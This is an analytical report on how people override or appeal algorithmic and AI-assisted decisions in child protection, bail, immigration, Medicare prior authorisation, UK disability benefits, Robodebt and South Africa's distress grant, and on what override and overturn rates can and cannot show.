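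The researchers then observed and interviewed 13 workers and supervisors in 2021. Many of them thought the tool scored families too high if they had used public services a lot, and too low if they could afford private ones. One caseworker explained that better-off people "go to private therapists", whose records the county doesn't hold. Black families in the county tend to have more contact with public services, so correcting for these scoring errors would reduce the racial gap even if workers didn't consider race. Five caseworkers did consider it, because they believed people reported Black families too readily.

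These explanations are plausible, but the arithmetic alone could have narrowed the gap. The paper's totals imply that staff dropped about 33 per cent of the children the rule would have investigated, and investigated about 42 per cent of those it would have dropped. Suppose they had overridden the rule at exactly those rates for both groups, choosing cases at random. The gap would have been

20 × (1 − 0.33 − 0.42) = 5 percentage points

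Random overrides would therefore have narrowed the gap more than the real ones did. (The calculation corrects an apparent misprint. The paper's text says staff investigated 29.5 per cent of white children against the rule, but its totals are consistent only with 19.5.)

Staff decided against investigating about 31 per cent of the Black children and 35 per cent of the white children whom the rule would have investigated. The paper reports these cases as 22.3 per cent of all Black children and 17.6 per cent of all white children. Those figures make staff look more lenient towards Black families, but only because the rule would have investigated a larger share of Black children. The difference between 31 and 35 per cent isn't evidence of bias either, because the Black children in that group may have had higher scores or more serious allegations.

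The county has never let the tool decide alone, so a more practical comparison is with what staff did before they had it. Three studies make that comparison:

- Cheng and colleagues found that the gap fell from 11.3 points to 9.
- Fogliato and colleagues, who counted referrals instead of children, found a gap of about 9 points both before and after.
- Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, used referrals from 2010 to 2019 and estimated that the tool reduced a gap of about 11 points by 3.3.

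Rittenhouse and colleagues have the longest series, and it includes later versions of the tool. They also found that the gap in how often children were removed from home within three months fell by about 1.7 points, or nearly half. To check this, they compared these referrals with those that state law already required the county to investigate, where the tool could make no difference. Rittenhouse's coauthors, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, helped design the tool, so it would be useful for someone independent to repeat the analysis. Together, the three studies provide no evidence that the tool widened the gap and some evidence that it narrowed it.

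A smaller gap isn't necessarily an improvement, because it could also come from missing children in danger. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that both kinds of error fell for Black and white children alike. They define an error by whether the county later removed the child from home, which is an official decision and depends partly on whether anyone investigated. Cheng and colleagues had the same problem measuring accuracy. The tool was better than the staff at predicting the outcomes it was built to predict, but the staff were also trying to judge whether a child was safe that day.

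The figures from 2016 to 2018 are for an earlier version of the tool. In November 2018 the county removed public assistance data from the model and added birth records. Alongside the existing default to investigate, it added a default that recommends dropping a referral if the score is low and the children are old enough. Staff can still investigate these referrals without a supervisor's approval. When either default applies, staff now see a notice instead of the score.

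### Scores that rarely changed a decision

Child-protection teams in Douglas County, Colorado, had a similar score but no mandatory flag. In a study published in January 2026, Eiermann and colleagues transcribed 41 of the teams' meetings, covering 207 reports. The county chose at random which teams could see the score. Those teams were supposed to discuss each report first, then look up the score and make a final decision.

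The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed the outcome. In one, a team had decided to drop an allegation of physical abuse, but after seeing a score of 16 it reconsidered some cuts that nobody had fully explained. In the other, a child in a sexual abuse allegation already had an open case, and a score of 20 prompted the team to alert the colleagues handling it. Across the reports, the researchers found no significant association between the score and the decision to investigate.

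Teams accepted the score without question when it matched what they had already decided, and looked for reasons the tool might be wrong when it didn't. They sometimes made a game of guessing the score before they looked. One team guessed 8, saw 15 and said it would stick with 8. Examining the tool's reasoning only when they disagreed with the score isn't automation bias, but it isn't a good way to find errors either.

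The order of events probably contributed, since the teams decided before they saw the score and then had a decision to defend. In the randomised trial by Grimon and Mills, also in Colorado, access to a score seemed to help children, so a score may be useful without visibly reversing many decisions. A score can also direct a team's attention before anyone has decided. The Douglas County teams knew that researchers were recording them, and the study covers only the first months of a tool that the county has since updated.

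*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) examines a tool used in a larger county in the western United States. Because of a technical limitation, the tool was available only in morning meetings. Morning and afternoon teams handled reports with the same average score. With the tool available, morning teams became somewhat less likely to investigate low-risk reports, and more likely to choose a less intrusive form of inquiry when they acted. The effects were small and faded over time.

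This comparison is weaker than a randomised trial. The researchers didn't have reliable labels for morning and afternoon meetings before the launch, so they couldn't check directly whether the two groups had followed the same trend. After the launch, morning teams sent 48 per cent of reports for further action and afternoon teams 37 per cent, which suggests that the sessions differed in other ways.

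The study reports an AI-assisted share, which agencies seldom publish. After the launch, teams consulted the score in 4,424 of 12,243 records, or 36 per cent. Even in the morning, they consulted it only about three quarters of the time. If the county had instead reported how often the tool was available, the figure would have overstated how often teams consulted it.

### Judges and risk scores

Evidence from American courts suggests that the Allegheny results may not hold elsewhere. Judges in many places see a score estimating how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another offence if released before trial. Fogliato and colleagues summarise studies of working systems, which found that the scores rarely produced the sharp fall in jail numbers that advocates had hoped for, largely because judges varied so much in how far they followed the recommendations.

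The economist Alex Albright found in 2019 that Kentucky judges' departures from the risk scores widened the racial gap in bail decisions. According to the summary by Fogliato and colleagues, the gap widened because judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, and because judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. The gap was larger than the recommendations alone would have produced, and larger than it had been in the judges' earlier decisions.

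Override rates do not measure whether overrides led to better outcomes. In the bail study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, most judges' overrides made their decisions worse. The remaining judges did better, so banning overrides would also prevent some good decisions. A court-wide average override rate would not identify those judges.

Maryland officials sometimes miscalculated the sentence that the state's guidelines recommended, and in 2012 Bushway and colleagues used those mistakes to see whether judges followed a wrong recommendation. According to Fogliato and colleagues' description of the results, judges sentencing violent offences became more lenient when the recommendation was mistakenly low, but tended to discount one that was mistakenly high. Allegheny's call workers showed roughly the opposite pattern during the glitch, noticing scores that were too low and struggling with flags that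 should not have been there. Staff evidently don't resist all errors equally. Which errors they resist may depend on which mistake they fear more, but this is a guess, since the two settings differ in many other ways.

### Immigration tools in Britain

The Home Office's immigration tools are harder to assess from outside. The department told the ICO that IPIC, its tool for prioritising cases, was meant to let staff spend their time on casework instead of "searching for the next suitable action". Rejecting a suggestion takes extra paperwork, which would distort any rejection rate the system produced.

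A second tool, introduced in November 2022, recommends whether somebody on immigration bail should wear a GPS ankle tag, carry a device instead or have neither. An official makes the final decision. Schwarzmann, a lawyer who has represented people with tags, writes in *The Computer Says So* (2024) that she knew of nobody the Home Office had told about the tool's involvement in their case. In August 2025 the campaign group Privacy International sent the regulator a complaint about both systems, *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*.

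The department has also used software to sort visa applications. An earlier tool rated them red, amber or green, partly by nationality, according to EIN, an immigration law information service. The Home Office agreed to abandon it in 2020 after a legal challenge. A newer system sends applications to different queues by complexity. The department told inspectors that this system "is not a decision-making tool", according to *An inspection of overstayers*. On that view, officials have nothing to override, though the queue could affect how closely somebody reads the application.

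The most complete British figures are for suspected sham marriages, and they cover outcomes, not overrides. Registry offices referred 107,432 cases to the Home Office between 2016 and 2022, according to records openDemocracy obtained through an information request. Officials dropped about 92,000 without a full investigation, with help from an algorithm since 2019, and investigated about 15,000. They found 1,319 sham marriages, 1.2 per cent of all referrals and about 9 per cent of those investigated.

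Roughly nine in ten investigations therefore ended without a finding against the couple. This is not the rate at which officials overrode the algorithm, because registrars raised the first suspicion and about half of the period came before the tool was introduced. The figures also don't measure how many sham marriages the tool missed, because nobody fully investigated the couples whose cases the department had dropped.

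### Comparing the rates

None of the figures in this table comes from a regular agency report.

| System and years | What the figure counts | Rate | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny, 2016–17 | Cases showing the mandatory flag that staff did not investigate | 34% | Researcher access (De-Arteaga and colleagues) |
| Allegheny, 2016–17 | The same, where the flag appeared by mistake | 43% | Researcher access (De-Arteaga and colleagues) |
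| Allegheny, 2016–18 | Children with the mandatory flag whose referral a supervisor dropped | 21% | Researcher access (Cheng and colleagues) |
| Allegheny, 2016–18 | Children for whom staff departed from a hypothetical cut-off of 15 | About 36% | Calculated from totals in Cheng and colleagues |
| UK sham marriage checks, 2016–22 | Investigations with no sham finding (not an override rate) | About 91% | Information request (openDemocracy) |

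The first and third rows describe the same flag in overlapping years, yet one rate is 34 per cent and the other is 21 per cent. Part of the difference may come from counting children instead of cases. In Rittenhouse and colleagues' data, the referrals that staff investigated involved slightly more children on average, so counting each child lowers the override rate. The two studies also cover different months and exclude different referrals. A newspaper that compared the two rates might mistake these differences in method for a decline in supervisors' willingness to challenge the tool.

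Allegheny's rates are high, which rules out routine approval of every flag but not badly chosen overrides.

A very low override rate would be just as ambiguous. Managers in some Polish employment offices discouraged or banned overrides, so the rate there could have been nearly the same whether the system was very accurate or very bad. The government abandoned the system in 2019.

To tell good overrides from bad ones, researchers need a later outcome that neither the tool nor the official controls. Grimon and Mills's trial used hospital records. In Allegheny, investigators who hadn't seen the score judged whether a family needed services, but only for the families that call workers had sent them. If staff wrongly dropped a referral and nobody reported the child again, the county's records would probably count the decision as correct. Investigating a small random sample of dropped referrals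 would expose more of these errors, but it would also send officials into homes where they had seen no reason to go.

An agency also has to keep a record of what its officials saw. Neither Allegheny County nor the researchers could reproduce the glitch afterwards, so the study was possible only because the county had stored the incorrect scores shown on screen. If it had kept only the corrected scores, staff who followed a mistaken flag would have appeared to investigate a low-scoring family for no obvious reason.

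## Who asks for a review and how often they win

Governments publish far more about appeals than about overrides, but they rarely separate appeals against AI-assisted decisions from other appeals. The nearest thing to direct evidence comes from WISeR, an American pilot in which companies use AI to screen requests for medical treatment. Longer-running statistics on American health insurance, American unemployment benefits and British disability benefits cover all decisions of a given type, with or without AI. This section uses them for comparison because they show how many people challenge a refusal and how often they succeed.

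### What an overturn rate leaves out

Suppose an agency refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them appeal and 80 win. If the tribunal is always right, 80 of the appealed refusals were wrong and 20 were right. The other 900 refusals could all have been right, which would put the agency's error rate at 8 per cent, or all wrong, which would put it at 98 per cent. The appeals therefore don't establish that the rate is 80 per cent, as a newspaper might report, or 8 per cent, as the agency might reply.

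In general, if people appeal a fraction *a* of refusals and win a fraction *w* of those appeals, the share of refusals that were wrong lies between

*aw* and 1 − *a*(1 − *w*)

The gap between the two limits is 1 − *a*, so it depends only on the share of people who appeal. A higher success rate moves the range up without narrowing it.

People who don't appeal may have weaker cases than those who do, because someone who knows she doesn't qualify has little reason to appeal. Or they may have equally strong cases but less money, time or help. A successful appeal doesn't always prove that the first decision was careless, since the claimant may have added a document the official never had.

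### Refusals in Medicare Advantage

Medicare is the US public health insurance programme for older people and some disabled people. Under Medicare Advantage, the government pays private insurers to provide the cover, and doctors must get an insurer's approval, called prior authorisation, before giving some treatments. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7 per cent. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed their decisions in 80.7 per cent of those appeals.

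In June 2024, 19 Medicare Advantage organisations refused 12 per cent of requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility, according to *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG). Patients and doctors appealed 18 per cent of those refusals and won 95 per cent of the appeals.

The table applies the formula to these figures, and to KFF's 2022 figures for traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself.

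| Refusals | Appealed | Overturned | Share wrong, at least | Share wrong, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% | 98% |
| Skilled nursing admissions, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% | 99% |
| Traditional Medicare, medical equipment, 2022 | 1.5% | 63.9% | 1% | 99% |
| Traditional Medicare, ambulance transport, 2022 | 19.6% | 26.3% | 5% | 86% |

Appeals over medical equipment succeeded more than twice as often as appeals over ambulances, but the minimum level of wrong refusals they establish is much lower. Ranking services by overturn rate could therefore easily put the wrong service at the top.

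According to KFF, the share of Medicare Advantage refusals that people appealed rose from 7.5 per cent in 2019 to 11.5 per cent in 2024, while the success rate stayed above 80 per cent in every year. Many people with good cases had probably been giving up without appealing, since the extra appeals should otherwise have pulled the success rate down. Insurers may also have changed what they refused.

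Regulators can also use overturn rates to decide what to investigate. One contractor, naviHealth, handled half of the skilled nursing requests. It refused 14 per cent of them, compared with 11 per cent when insurers handled requests themselves, and insurers reversed 97 per cent of its refusals on appeal. HHS OIG concludes that the contractors' training and supervision may be inadequate. None of these figures shows whether software contributed to a refusal.

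### Checking refusals at random

HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* covers a random sample of 250 refusals that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage organisations issued in one week of June 2019. Coding experts checked every file, and physicians read the medical records in some of them. They found that 13 per cent of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. For a simple random sample of that size, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points.

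On their own, the 2019 appeal figures are consistent with an error rate anywhere from about 6 to 99 per cent. Combining them with the one-week sample gives a rough idea of who appealed. If successful appeals exposed 6 of the 13 percentage points of error, about half of the wrong refusals went unchallenged. Roughly one in thirteen unappealed refusals was wrong, compared with four in five appealed ones. The estimate is crude because the sample covers only one week and some appeals succeed because of new documents. Still, it suggests that most people who appeal were wrongly refused, and that far too few wrongly refused people appeal.

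HHS OIG also found causes in the sample: some insurers had applied their own criteria, such as requiring an X-ray before approving a more advanced scan, and others said that documents were missing when the records they had were sufficient. HHS OIG made three recommendations to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare. By July 2025, HHS OIG had recorded all three as implemented, including one for new guidance on insurers' own criteria.

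Such checks are routine in American unemployment insurance. According to a Department of Labor notice, the states draw weekly random samples of the claims they have paid and refused, and independent state investigators audit them. *Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025) reports that investigators checking refusals interview people again instead of relying on the file, and that each state samples at least 150 refusals a year for each of three broad grounds. Over ten years, between 9 and 19 per cent of all refusals were improper.

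The published tables give a second rate that excludes improper refusals that had already been corrected, through an appeal or otherwise, before the investigators arrived. Comparing the two rates shows what share of improper refusals had been corrected by then, which a count of appeals cannot show.

The samples are small, but large enough to reveal a serious problem. In 2023, 35 per cent of Georgia's refusals for insufficient earnings were improper, against 11 per cent nationally. Georgia's figure comes from 146 cases and has a margin of about 8 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Wrong wage records accounted for 98 per cent of the errors in that group, so the state could start by fixing its records. Error rates also depend heavily on what counts as an error. In California, investigators found some fault in 97 per cent of refusals for insufficient earnings, but only 26 per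 cent were improper, because most of the faults were procedural and the worker still didn't qualify.

### From reconsideration to tribunal in Britain

The British statistics closest to Denise Harlow's claim cover Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a benefit for people with long-term disabilities. Someone who disagrees with a PIP decision must ask the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) for a reconsideration before appealing to a tribunal. DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) follows 3.6 million initial decisions made after an assessment between January 2021 and December 2025.

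| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Decisions for which someone requested a reconsideration | 20% |
| Completed reconsiderations that changed the award | 16% |
| Completed reconsiderations that led to an appeal | 34% |
| Appeals the department conceded before a hearing | 19% |
| Decisions overturned, among those cleared at a hearing | 65% |
| Decisions overturned at a hearing, among all initial decisions | 3% |

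Claimants win 65 per cent of hearings, but tribunals overturn 3 per cent of all decisions. The 3 per cent figure leaves out most corrections. Reconsiderations changed about another 3 per cent of decisions and the department conceded about 1 per cent before a hearing, which brings the total to roughly 7 per cent. That total is not the share of refusals that were corrected, because 54 per cent of the original decisions were awards and some people were disputing the amount.

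Many claimants drop out between reconsideration and appeal. Of every 100 completed reconsiderations, 16 changed the award and 34 led to an appeal, so at least 50 ended with no change and, so far, no appeal. If a third of those claimants would have won at a hearing, appeals from this group would change about as many awards as reconsideration does. Nobody knows how many would have won, but re-checking a random sample of unchanged reconsiderations would give an estimate.

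The same release also gives a figure of 28 per cent for reconsiderations that changed an award, over nearly the same five years. This is not directly comparable with the 16 per cent, which covers only initial decisions after an assessment. The 28 per cent covers every kind of PIP decision, including reviews of existing awards and refusals issued before any assessment, for instance because a claimant returned a form late.

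Early concessions matter more for people whose existing award DWP has reviewed. DWP conceded 45 per cent of their appeals before a hearing and lost 80 per cent of those that were heard.

Benefit appeals have since risen. The Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) counts 46,000 new social security and child support appeals between April and June 2026, up 55 per cent on a year earlier. Claimants won 60 per cent of the cases that the tribunal cleared at a hearing, the same as the year before. That figure doesn't show whether the new appellants have cases as good as the old ones, because the average case took 37 weeks and most of those decided in the spring had begun before most of the increase. The success rate varies by benefit, from 67 per cent for PIP to 45 per cent for Universal Credit.

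### Medicare's AI pilot

The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, which began in January 2026, requires traditional Medicare patients in six states to get advance approval for more than a dozen procedures. Private companies carry out the reviews with tools that include AI, and a clinician must review every refusal. Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026) cites Washington Post figures for Texas, where about 62 per cent of requests were approved at first and 84 per cent were approved after a physician reviewed the rest.

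On those numbers, physicians approved 22 of every 38 requests that had failed at the first stage, or 58 per cent. This is close to an override rate if the physician's review was part of the company's standard process, but it is an overturn rate if the review took place only because a doctor or patient objected. The two percentages are consistent with either possibility, and they cover one state in the pilot's first months.

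The companies earn money from requests that don't end in a paid claim. However, a company loses its payment for a case when the patient wins on appeal, according to Hanson (2026) in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. That penalty works only if people appeal. In 2022, patients and providers appealed 6.4 per cent of refusals in traditional Medicare and won 28.7 per cent of those appeals. At those rates, a company would forfeit its payment on fewer than 2 per cent of refusals. CMS has said that it will also penalise inappropriate refusals directly, which may be the stronger deterrent.

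CMS appears to hold much better figures than the public does. Think Global Health asked two of the companies about refusals for its article *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans*. One said CMS tracks the rates, and the other said CMS governs the data. Members of Congress then wrote to CMS asking for the number of approvals, refusals and dismissals in each state, and for the appeal rate (Office of Rep. DelBene, 2026).

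The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for records and published about 1,000 pages in September. Writing for the group in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, Cohen (2026) says they show widespread delays and refusals of care. The group published a second batch in October, alongside *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026). This batch included letters in which CMS challenged four of the six companies over backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of refusals. The agency was evidently using its monitoring to supervise the companies between January and March. But the Senate had no access to those letters when it voted in July to keep the pilot, a vote reported in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026).

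### When insurers had to publish

Two laws already require private firms to publish the kind of figures that reformers want from public agencies. These firms have customers and competitors, so they may respond differently from a benefits office.

A 2024 CMS rule requires insurers in Medicare Advantage, Medicaid (the programme for people on low incomes) and the federal marketplace for individual insurance to post prior-authorisation figures on their websites every year. The first reports, for 2025, were due by 31 March 2026 and had to give the percentages of requests approved and refused, the percentage approved after appeal, and the average and median response times. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected the reports of 14 large insurers.

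| Programme | Standard requests refused | Appealed refusals overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care | 14% | 47% |
| Federal marketplace | 18% | 43% |

The rule doesn't require insurers to state how many people appealed. Without that number, nobody can calculate even the minimum share of wrong refusals. An insurer that reports 0 per cent approved on appeal may have rejected every appeal or received none. Medicare Advantage insurers must separately report their appeal counts to CMS, which is why the longer series exists.

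The figures were also hard to compare. CMS offered a template but didn't require it, and most insurers chose other formats. Some marketplace insurers gave a national average instead of state figures, and one Medicaid insurer calculated its appeal figure differently from the rest. KFF couldn't find the marketplace report of CVS, one of the larger insurers, and its earlier *Insurers' Prior Authorization Data Offers Little Insight* (2026) had described finding the reports as the first obstacle.

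A refusal rate is misleading even when insurers calculate it correctly. In 2024, UnitedHealth refused 12.8 per cent of Medicare Advantage requests and Elevance refused 4.2 per cent. But UnitedHealth received one request per member and Elevance received three, so each refused about 13 requests for every 100 members. Elevance's lower rate may only mean that it requires approval for many services it nearly always approves.

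This also helps explain why KFF's two reports give different refusal rates for Medicare Advantage, 7.7 per cent for 2024 and 12 per cent for 2025. The earlier figure is a share of all requests. The later one averages the large insurers' rates, weighted by membership, which gives more weight to insurers that receive few requests but refuse a large share of them. The overturn rates of 81 and 67 per cent also come from different calculations, so the fall between them isn't evidence that insurers became stricter on appeal.

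CMS expected people to use the figures when choosing insurance. KFF thinks many would struggle to interpret them, though intermediaries such as KFF can help. The clearest response so far has come from CMS, which told insurers in July 2026 that a page nobody can reach by ordinary navigation doesn't count as public. It has also proposed making them publish the underlying numbers, but not figures for each type of treatment. A bill in Congress would go further in one respect, by making Medicare Advantage plans report how many requests they approved or refused using technology such as AI.

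It is too early to credit publication with changing insurers' conduct. A group of insurers promised faster approvals in June 2025, before the first reports appeared. Massachusetts is a better example of figures leading to action, though the state relied on figures it collected itself. In 2025 it ordered insurers to submit detailed counts for each type of service, and it published an analysis the next year. It then banned prior authorisation for a range of services, including some, such as physiotherapy, for which insurers received many requests and approved most of them. The state had counts detailed enough to identify pointless checks and the power to abolish them.

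### Platforms and automated moderation

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except the smallest, to report at least once a year on the content they remove or restrict. They must state how many complaints users made, how often the platform reversed its decision, and how accurate their automated tools are, with an indication of the error rate. The largest platforms must break the accuracy figures down by EU language. Platforms may not use automated tools alone to decide complaints.

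In one respect this is closer to what an agency using AI would need to publish, because the American rule has no field for a tool's error rate. But the Act doesn't say how to measure that rate. A platform could estimate it for all removals by re-checking a random sample. If it instead divided successful complaints by total removals, it would get only a minimum, and it could make its tools look more accurate by making complaints harder to file.

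Platforms at first used their own formats, which made comparison difficult. The European Commission adopted common templates in November 2024, and platforms had to collect data to match them from July 2025. The first reports using the templates were due only in early 2026, so there is no long comparable series to show whether publication improved moderation. Even with one, a falling reversal rate could mean that platforms made fewer mistakes or that reviewers became less willing to overturn decisions.

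### Why people don't appeal

Official statistics include the number of people who appeal but seldom the reasons others don't, so most of the evidence on those reasons is indirect. The hardest reason to measure is lack of awareness, including not knowing that the agency used AI.

The effort an appeal takes affects how many people file one. KFF describes insurance appeals as complicated and time-consuming for patients and doctors. The share of refusals that people appealed in 2024 ranged from 1.6 per cent at Kaiser to 19.9 per cent at CVS. Differences in patients' determination are unlikely to explain the whole range, though some of it may arise because the insurers cover different treatments and Kaiser runs its own hospitals.

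The effects of fees and deadlines are easier to see. Of the appeals in the British immigration tribunal that ended between April and June 2026, 17 per cent ended because nobody had paid the fee, up from 9 per cent a year earlier, according to *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly*. Another 9 per cent were invalid or late. Some of these appellants may have changed their minds, but no judge considered whether they were right.

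Delay is hardest on people who need money now. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs?* (2026) describes tribunals as quicker than traditional courts would be, but a PIP claimant typically waits about six weeks for a reconsideration and then 37 weeks for the tribunal, the average for benefit appeals. Denise was lucky to win five months after her refusal. O'Rourke points out that a laid-off worker who appeals must still pay rent while waiting. For that worker, taking any job on offer may make more sense than pursuing a good case.

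Claimants may also fear losing an existing award. Over the past five years, when PIP claimants reported a change of circumstances, DWP raised 44 per cent of awards and reduced or ended 9 per cent. These were not reconsiderations, but they show that asking the department to look again carries some risk.

Programmes can get more cases reviewed by referring them automatically. If a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes to an independent reviewer without anyone having to ask. Medicaid managed care and the federal marketplace have no such step. KFF reports that HHS OIG has suggested the prospect of outside review makes Medicare Advantage insurers examine first appeals more carefully, which may help explain their higher overturn rate. The three programmes serve different people, so the comparison is only suggestive. Automatic referral also doesn't help the large majority who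 never make a first appeal.

Helping people who have already asked may be easier. In 2019 the British department began contacting PIP claimants, where appropriate, to collect more evidence during a reconsideration. The share of reconsiderations that changed the award rose from 23 per cent in January to 39 per cent in December. Requests also reached a record in the quarter to October, although that could reflect the number of decisions the department was issuing. The department ran no control group, and the share that changed has since fallen to 26 per cent. But it is easy to see why such contact would work, since one phone call to Denise would have exposed the wrong figure.

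## Case reports of decisions people could not contest

Most of what we know about people who never managed to appeal comes from inquiries, court judgments and news reports on how particular systems failed. Five cases, from Australia, South Africa, the Netherlands, Arkansas and Spain, show how errors continued because people received no notice or reviewers had no power to correct them.

Case reports are a poor guide to how common such failures are, because a failure is reported only after somebody exposes it. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) collected 43 disputes from an incident database, earlier research and the press, and kept only those in which identifiable people made specific demands. A system that wrongly refused thousands of people who never complained would not have been included. Four of the five systems described here applied fixed rules,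 and only the Dutch one used a model that learned from past cases. A claimant faces much the same obstacles with either kind of system, though experts can check a fixed rule more easily once they have seen it.

### Robodebt

In 2015, Australia's welfare agency began a scheme, later called Robodebt, to recover money it believed it had overpaid. A person's benefit depended on what they earned each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods, often a whole year. Where the agency had no fortnightly figures, it divided the year's income by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight.

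Suppose a woman claims benefit for 13 fortnights while she has no work, then finds a job and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. Her income for the year is A$26,000, which the software averages to A$1,000 a fortnight. She appears to have hidden A$13,000 of income while on benefit, although she reported everything correctly.

The Robodebt letters asked people to confirm or correct an income figure, but didn't explain that the agency would average it if they didn't reply. Schneider, in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, adds that the letters left out phone numbers, sent people to a website and demanded payslips from years earlier. The burden of proof moved from the agency to the person said to owe money.

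People could ask for an internal review and then appeal to a tribunal, and some won. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that averaged income could not by itself prove a debt. The agency didn't appeal, but it kept averaging income. The tribunal didn't publish its first-instance decisions on social security, so others with the same kind of debt were unlikely to hear of them.

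The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept it until November 2019, according to a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). Litigation ended it. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court, the agency recalculated it as zero, which left the court little to decide. Deanna Amato's case went further, and the government conceded in November 2019 that her debt was unlawful. The judge who approved a settlement in 2021 found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million of it.

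Catherine Holmes, who led the royal commission, recommended in a sealed chapter that certain people face civil or criminal proceedings. She referred parts of her report to four bodies, including the federal police and the anti-corruption commission, but the names stayed secret (The New Daily, 2023). The Australian Government assigned "ultimate responsibility" to ministers in the previous government. In 2024 the public service commissioner found that 12 current and former officials had broken the service's code of conduct. The government agreed in 2025 to pay victims a further A$475 million.

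The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) set out its main proposals on automation in recommendation 17.1. It called for a legal framework, a clear path to review, plain-language explanations on departmental websites, and the release of "business rules and algorithms" so that independent experts can examine them.

Publishing the business rules would probably have exposed Robodebt's flaw fastest, since anyone who knows the benefit rules can see what is wrong with dividing annual income by 26. A website notice would have done less for people who had only a letter to go on. But critics were already attacking the scheme in 2016, and it ran for nearly three more years. Earlier publication would have helped only if somebody with the power to stop the scheme had acted on it.

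Several of the commission's other recommendations deal with that problem. Recommendation 17.2 proposes a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. Others would bring significant tribunal rulings to senior officials' attention and have the tribunal publish important first-instance decisions. Recommendation 18.1 would stop the agency from recovering a debt while the person disputes it, unless the law expressly allows recovery.

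The government accepted, at least in principle, 56 of the 57 recommendations on the Robodebt royal commission's list. It did not adopt the last, unnumbered one, which would end the automatic secrecy of cabinet documents. Parliament had not passed the framework from recommendation 17.1 by April 2026, when independent MP Kate Chaney complained in *Safeguards are urgently needed to prevent a Robodebt repeat* (2026) that new tools in aged care and disability support gave staff little scope to override them.

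### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for working-age adults with little or no income. It now pays R370 (about US$23) a month. Since April 2022, people have had to apply online. According to the judgment in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025), the social security agency, SASSA, looks for the applicant in government databases covering tax, unemployment insurance and student aid, and asks banks how much money reached the applicant's account that month. A total above R624 disqualifies the applicant. The check counts loans and money held for a relative in the same way as wages.

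On appeal, the state's lawyer argued that SASSA tells people why it refused them, and that they can then correct the database that caused the problem. A lawyer for the Global Center on AI Governance, which joined the case to assist the court, replied that a "bare rejection delivered online" falls short of what the constitution requires. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports both arguments. Twala had already called it absurd to make applicants responsible for keeping the government's records up to date.

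Refused applicants had 90 days to appeal, again online, to an independent tribunal. The regulations barred them from submitting evidence they had not given SASSA when they applied, and the application form accepted only answers to its questions. An applicant who had received R700 for her sister's school fees therefore could not prove what the money was for at either stage. The tribunal only checked the databases again.

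Very few appeals succeeded. The Citizen quotes the social development department as saying it approved around 2 per cent of roughly 10 million appeals, though the 112,000 approvals reported in the same article are closer to 1 per cent. In August 2026 the applicants' lawyer told the appeal court that people were filing a million appeals a month and losing 99 per cent of them. The low success rate does not show that the original decisions were correct, because the tribunal consults the same records as SASSA.

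The director of appeals gave The Citizen a different explanation, that better data checks were now detecting ineligible people. That may be true of many appellants. But a university research unit estimated in 2021 that the checks were wrongly rejecting 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, partly because the unemployment data were one to two years old. The estimate is rough and predates the current rules. The state never answered the sworn statements of claimants whom the databases had wrongly excluded, and SASSA itself had called the bank check a "blunt instrument" in its reports.

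Applications to SASSA fell from 15.8 million in March 2022 to 8.1 million in April, and approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. SASSA approved 69 per cent of applications in both months, so a report that gave only the refusal rate would have shown no change. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), an article by a legal scholar at the Global Center, attributes the fall to the new digital process. That process can't account for all of it, because the government also cut the income limit from R595 to R350 in April, before a legal settlement raised it to R624.

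Twala ruled for the applicants in January 2025. He declared the online-only rule, the database checks and the bank checks unconstitutional, and defined income as money that a person receives regularly from work, business or investments. He also deleted the word "not" from the appeal regulation so that people could submit new evidence. The state had already conceded that the appeal was too narrow. It asked for about two years to fix the problems, but Twala gave it four months to produce plans for late payments and for raising the grant. He criticised the department and SASSA for leaving the Treasury to answer most of the case.

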